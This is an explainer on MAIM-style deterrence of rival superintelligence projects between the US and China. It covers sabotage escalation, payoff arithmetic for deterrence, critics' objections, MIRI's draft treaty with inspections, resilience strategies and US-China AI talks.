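MAIM's supporters believe that no superpower would stand by while a rival used AI to gain total dominance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives two reasons for alarm. If only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. It could also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

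The main trigger for a response is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from the AI-assisted research that companies already do.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, lists the possible responses to a rival's AI project in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). They range from covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Spying comes first, because a state has to know about a project before it can threaten it. Starting with the mildest measures gives the builder a chance to stop and lets the attacker see whether harsher ones are necessary.

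Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to discuss in advance which projects would provoke them and how they would respond. States would allow some inspection and deliberately leave their AI projects vulnerable enough that rivals wouldn't think they were preparing for dominance. Delaney suggests two further measures for anyone who favors MAIM. Companies could build data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could see what they were doing.

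Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a rival's project before it is finished. Unless the builder is about to strike, stopping the project is preventive in the sense used here, although MAIM's supporters call it preemption. If the project is already under way, the threat is also compellence, which is usually harder than deterrence.

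### How likely does a strike have to be?

Suppose a state gains G if it finishes its AI and loses H if an attack stops it. Its rival detects the project in time with probability d and then attacks with probability w. If every attack succeeds, the state's expected payoff from building is (1 − d × w) × G − d × w × H. Its payoff from not building is zero, so the threat deters it if d × w is greater than G/(G + H).

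If G is 3 and H is 1, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a strike after detection must exceed 0.75 to deter the builder. A rival with a 90% chance of detecting the project and a 90% chance of then striking reaches 0.81, which is enough. A rival with only a 50% chance of detecting it cannot get above 0.5, even if it would be certain to strike after detection, so the builder would not be deterred. If strikes stop the project only 80% of the time and failed ones do the builder no harm, the first rival's 0.81 falls to about 0.65, and the builder goes ahead.

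The table shows how the required product changes when the builder's other gains and losses change.

| Change to the example | d × w has to exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| The attack does five times as much damage (H = 5) | 0.375 |
| The builder gets benefits worth 1.5 for holding back | 0.375 |
| Holding back costs the builder 1, because it expects its rival to build instead | 1, so no threat is enough |

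In this example, a reward of 1.5 has the same effect as raising the threatened damage from 1 to 5. Offering the reward may also be safer, because a threat of much greater damage is harder to believe and more likely to start a war.

The last row resembles an objection from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well keep building. MAIM should reduce this problem, because a state that stops building can still sabotage its rival. But the state has to trust its own spies and saboteurs to find and stop the rival's project.

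Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat can be useful even when it fails to stop a project. The builder might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack, or spend money on defenses instead of research. If it refused to negotiate and kept strengthening its defenses, other states would have better evidence of its intentions. These benefits are plausible, but slowing a race and learning more about it would achieve less than deterring a state from building superintelligence.

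### What are the main objections?

#### Unclear red lines

An AI project may never reach a definite point where it becomes a threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this with the launch of nuclear missiles, which nobody could mistake for routine activity. MIRI adds that fully automated AI research is about the latest point at which a rival could respond. An earlier line is hard to draw because AI abilities overlap. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and even its developers cannot predict how much better.

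Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require an exact red line. American generals have said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. Courts similarly enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably." Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague a red line, but think that regular talks and small early attacks could show a state which AI activities its rivals would not tolerate.

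Deterring attacks on the power grid is an imperfect comparison for deterring AI projects, because everyone would notice if the grid went down. Outsiders might not know whether AI was doing 80% or 100% of a company's research, and the company's own managers might disagree. Rivals may also have left the grid alone for reasons unrelated to American threats.

#### Poor observation

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to monitor one another's progress than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. MIRI points out a circular argument in the original proposal. Threats of sabotage are supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an activity it cannot see, and it may need the inspections to see it. It could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as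 ordinary data centers or factories, but Abecassis knows of no precedent for this and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence is dangerous when states can't observe each other's projects well, whether or not they adopt MAIM. They also expect spying to be fairly easy, because security at most AI companies is very lax. Later, states could add methods such as checking where chips are or using AI to help inspect data centers.

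MAIM did not create the problem of poor information, but a strategy of timely attacks depends on good information more than most alternatives do. MAIM could also make information worse, because a builder that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work. In the example, a fall in the chance of detection from 90% to 50% is enough to make deterrence impossible.

#### Rapid final progress

Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion might finish before a rival could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja summarize his worry as being that a recursion could take only days or weeks, and reply that most projections allow months or years. They add that if a recursion were too fast, states could agree on earlier red lines and enforce them through inspections.

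A few months might be too short for a rival state to detect and stop an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Suppose, hypothetically, that the recursion takes six months. If the rival's spies need two months to notice it, its leaders need two more to agree on a response, and an ultimatum lasts one month, the rival has one month left to act. If the recursion takes three months, it ends before the leaders agree on a response. Escalating gradually from mild sabotage to strikes makes the threat clearer and lowers the risk of war, but it takes time the rival may not have.

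The other danger is that the builder finishes first and uses its AI to block the attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by Mazarr, argues that a state able to reach superintelligence before being attacked could in effect nullify its rival's threat.

#### Dispersed and copied systems

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would stop a determined state, because it could rebuild its data centers, put them underground or spread training over many sites. MIRI notes that developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice sabotage and could return to an earlier saved version of the model. In the strategy exercises that Abecassis describes, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other in secret, and both keep advancing, but more slowly. He had not seen spying, cyberattacks or even strikes halt AI development in any exercise. Mazarr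 adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that moving them underground would be difficult. Powerful states could also cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending against these threats would take so much time and effort that it would slow the builder even if nobody attacked. A commenter defending MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing a model is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the thief and the builder.

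This reply is strongest during a very large training run and much weaker once the builder has copied a finished model. Theft could then work where bombing could not, by giving the rival the same model. But the rival would also need enough chips to run it, and if the AI was dangerous because people could not control it, a second copy would increase the danger.

#### Escalation between nuclear powers

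A strike on AI data centers could lead to a much larger war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and the United States might then dismiss their threats as a bluff. Governments still regard training AI as legitimate and firing missiles at data centers as outrageous. MIRI expects sabotage alone to cause only delays, which may not deter a state that hopes to dominate the world. The attacker might then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would increase the risk of war.

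Hendrycks and Khoja consider the bid for dominance to be the real aggression and the sabotage to be self-defense. They expect other governments to accept this view, just as governments accepted ideas about nuclear deterrence that would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say that MAIM can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, because a state that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it.

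Anonymous sabotage may make an AI project less attractive, but it cannot easily serve as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited attacks to show the state building the project that it has crossed a line. If that state blames a faulty cable, it learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. The attacker can make the warning clear by revealing its role, but the other state then knows whom to retaliate against.

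#### How likely is MAIM to slow AI development?

Delaney gives rough probabilities for a case in which the United States leads and China threatens its AI projects. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI development by six months or more.

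Adding ten percentage points to each of his guesses raises the result to 39%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15%. His figures also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which would make the danger not much less likely than the benefit. That outcome could range from a race that continues despite sabotage to a major war.

### Would an agreement make the threat more believable?

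MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. The idea of using military force to uphold such a limit is older than MAIM. In 2023 the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI and said participating countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

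MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, would create a coalition led by the United States and China and open to all countries. Members would ban the largest training runs and unmonitored groups of chips, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

Suppose the United States discovered the unexplained building from the opening scenario in China after both countries had joined the treaty. It could send China a formal query, which China would have to acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the United States could ask the treaty's Executive Council for an inspection. China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. Each country could face up to 20 of these inspections a year.

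For a serious breach, the council could demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. In the version from *If Anyone Builds It*, Protective Actions include the use of force. A state that thought another member had misused Article XII could file a complaint.

These rules would make threats to attack more credible. An undeclared group of chips would itself be a violation, so an attacker would not have to prove what the model in the building was for. Other members would have agreed to the limit, so they might be less likely to condemn a response. In the earlier example, suppose a treaty raised the chance of detection from 50% to 90% and the chance of a strike on a detected project from 60% to 90%. The chance that the project would be both detected and struck would rise from 30% to 81%, just enough to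 deter the builder.

The treaty would also do more than MAIM to make assurances believable. Inspectors could confirm that a state had complied, and the state could keep using its chips under supervision. If supervised use were worth 0.5 to the builder, the product would only need to exceed 0.625. Whistleblower protections, including asylum, would give both governments another way to learn about cheating.

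However, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would be suspicious, but it would not settle whether the suspicion was justified. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors.

The restrictions on research would be even harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and monitor where they work. But they admit that a handful of people using ordinary hardware might escape notice. They also accept that neither government is ready to sign such a treaty, and that leaders might later abandon the treaty to build superintelligence themselves if they feared a secret project.

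The treaty would make a violation clearer and a strike easier to justify, but a violator with nuclear weapons could still retaliate. Accepting inspections does not guarantee that a state will be safe from attack either, since the IAEA was visiting Iranian facilities almost daily when Israel attacked in June 2025. A threat to enforce the treaty militarily would probably be most believable against a small country that the United States and China both wanted to stop, and least believable when made by one of them against the other.

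Vaynman and Volpe's less ambitious plan, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, would make military AI recognizable without halting AI development. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel," would set the standards. Companies might join to win government contracts, keep access to valuable markets and get help with the cost of compliance. But those benefits would not tempt a state that was hiding a military program.

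### Could states make attacks less tempting?

Mueller, in the same volume, takes the perspective of a state that wants to protect its own AI program and groups the ways to discourage an attack into three approaches.

| Approach | How it discourages an attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Defenses, concealment and spare capacity make success unlikely | The state pays in advance, and the attacker can look for a weak point |
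| Threaten and respond | Retaliation would make the attack too costly | Threats are less believable against small attacks and may fail against hidden ones |
| Reassure and reward | Openness or shared benefits make peace more attractive | The rival may doubt the promises, and shared technology makes it stronger |

Even effective defenses can fail to deter attacks. A missile strike is expensive, but some cyberattacks cost so little that a rival has reason to try them even with a small chance of success. Mueller includes attacks on the rival's ability to strike under "protect and preempt." Such attacks could make a defensive strategy a cause of war.

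Threats of retaliation have a different problem. The leading state could believably threaten to destroy one of the attacker's data centers in return, but a state that is losing the race might gladly accept that exchange because its own data center is worth less. The leading state would then have to threaten something worse, which is harder to believe.

Governments will probably combine the three approaches, but some of the measures conflict. For example, a state cannot make its data centers as safe as possible while leaving them exposed to reassure its rival. Mueller recommends starting with measures that interfere little with the other approaches, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify who carried out a cyberattack. Spare capacity costs money, though, and private companies may resist paying for it.

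In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defenses against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They want the country to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep its options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

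This approach has a practical advantage over MAIM, because the United States could start without China's consent and without correctly judging how close China was to superintelligence. But it would not stop China from building superintelligence, and if superintelligence could defeat any defense, surviving the early stages of the race would not be enough. Resilience looks much more attractive if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, since a country would then have time to respond to new weapons.

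Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs. Both would gather more intelligence and keep investing in AI so that neither fell far behind. They would also prepare their societies for AI-enabled cyberattacks, terrorism and accidents, which he considers more likely than one country suddenly becoming dominant.

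He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields. In that case, neither government would face a single moment when it had to attack or submit. If he is wrong and one country suddenly pulls ahead, the other would have a strong reason to break its promise. He also proposes that states learn as much as they can about rivals' programs while hiding and dispersing parts of their own. If both did this well, each might know too little about the other to feel secure.

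### Would restraint by the leading country reassure its rivals?

A country that leads in AI could reduce its rivals' fear by limiting which systems it builds or how it uses them. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI models not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a new AI without that rule. If this worked, it would also bind future presidents, which ordinary promises cannot do.

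China would need to examine the models to know that the rule existed, and even then it could suspect that the United States had another model without it. Delaney thinks the United States might also be unwilling to restrict itself so much. He suggests that China could be less afraid even without such a rule, because a country that is almost certain to win a war might still find it too damaging, especially if a few of the enemy's nuclear weapons survived. But China might not want to stake its survival on the United States reasoning this way.

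A state's restraint is easier to believe when it serves that state's own interests. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* summarizes the dangers that Katzke and Futerman see in a race to superintelligence: war between great powers, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy. A government that feared losing control of AI or damaging liberal democracy would have reason to slow down even if it trusted China completely. Chinese officials might find that motive more convincing than a promise made for their benefit.

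The size of a country's lead limits how long it can pause on its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause that long might allow more safety testing or negotiation, but the United States would give up its lead without assurance that China would stop too. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly, so a rival that already distrusts the leading country may see its restraint as a trick or a sign of technical trouble.

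### What could talks between the United States and China achieve?

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two governments would begin a formal dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had not yet formally announced it, though Trump confirmed that he and President Xi Jinping had discussed guardrails. After another summit in September, the US government announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November, and Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

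China and the United States had little earlier cooperation to build on. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but not much followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

The American and Chinese governments both worry that terrorists and criminal gangs will misuse AI, as the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says new American models have found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and it expects Chinese models to do the same soon. Criminals could use either country's models to attack banks in both.

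Dangers like these are easier to discuss than the balance of power. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical advice on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, leaving out export controls and Chinese access to American models. They also want technical experts to attend alongside senior officials, a lesson they draw from a stalled 2024 meeting in Geneva.

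Talks limited to topics like preventing cybercrime are more likely to last, but they leave out the questions most likely to lead to an attack, such as whether either government has a secret program and what it would do with superintelligence. Regular meetings could still help officials learn whom to call and which explanations to believe.

In the opening scenario, the watching state could use an incident channel to ask about the building before ordering a strike. If the building was harmless, its owner could invite a visit or provide records the watching state could check. If it housed a secret program, the owner would probably lie, and would learn from the question that its rival had found the site.
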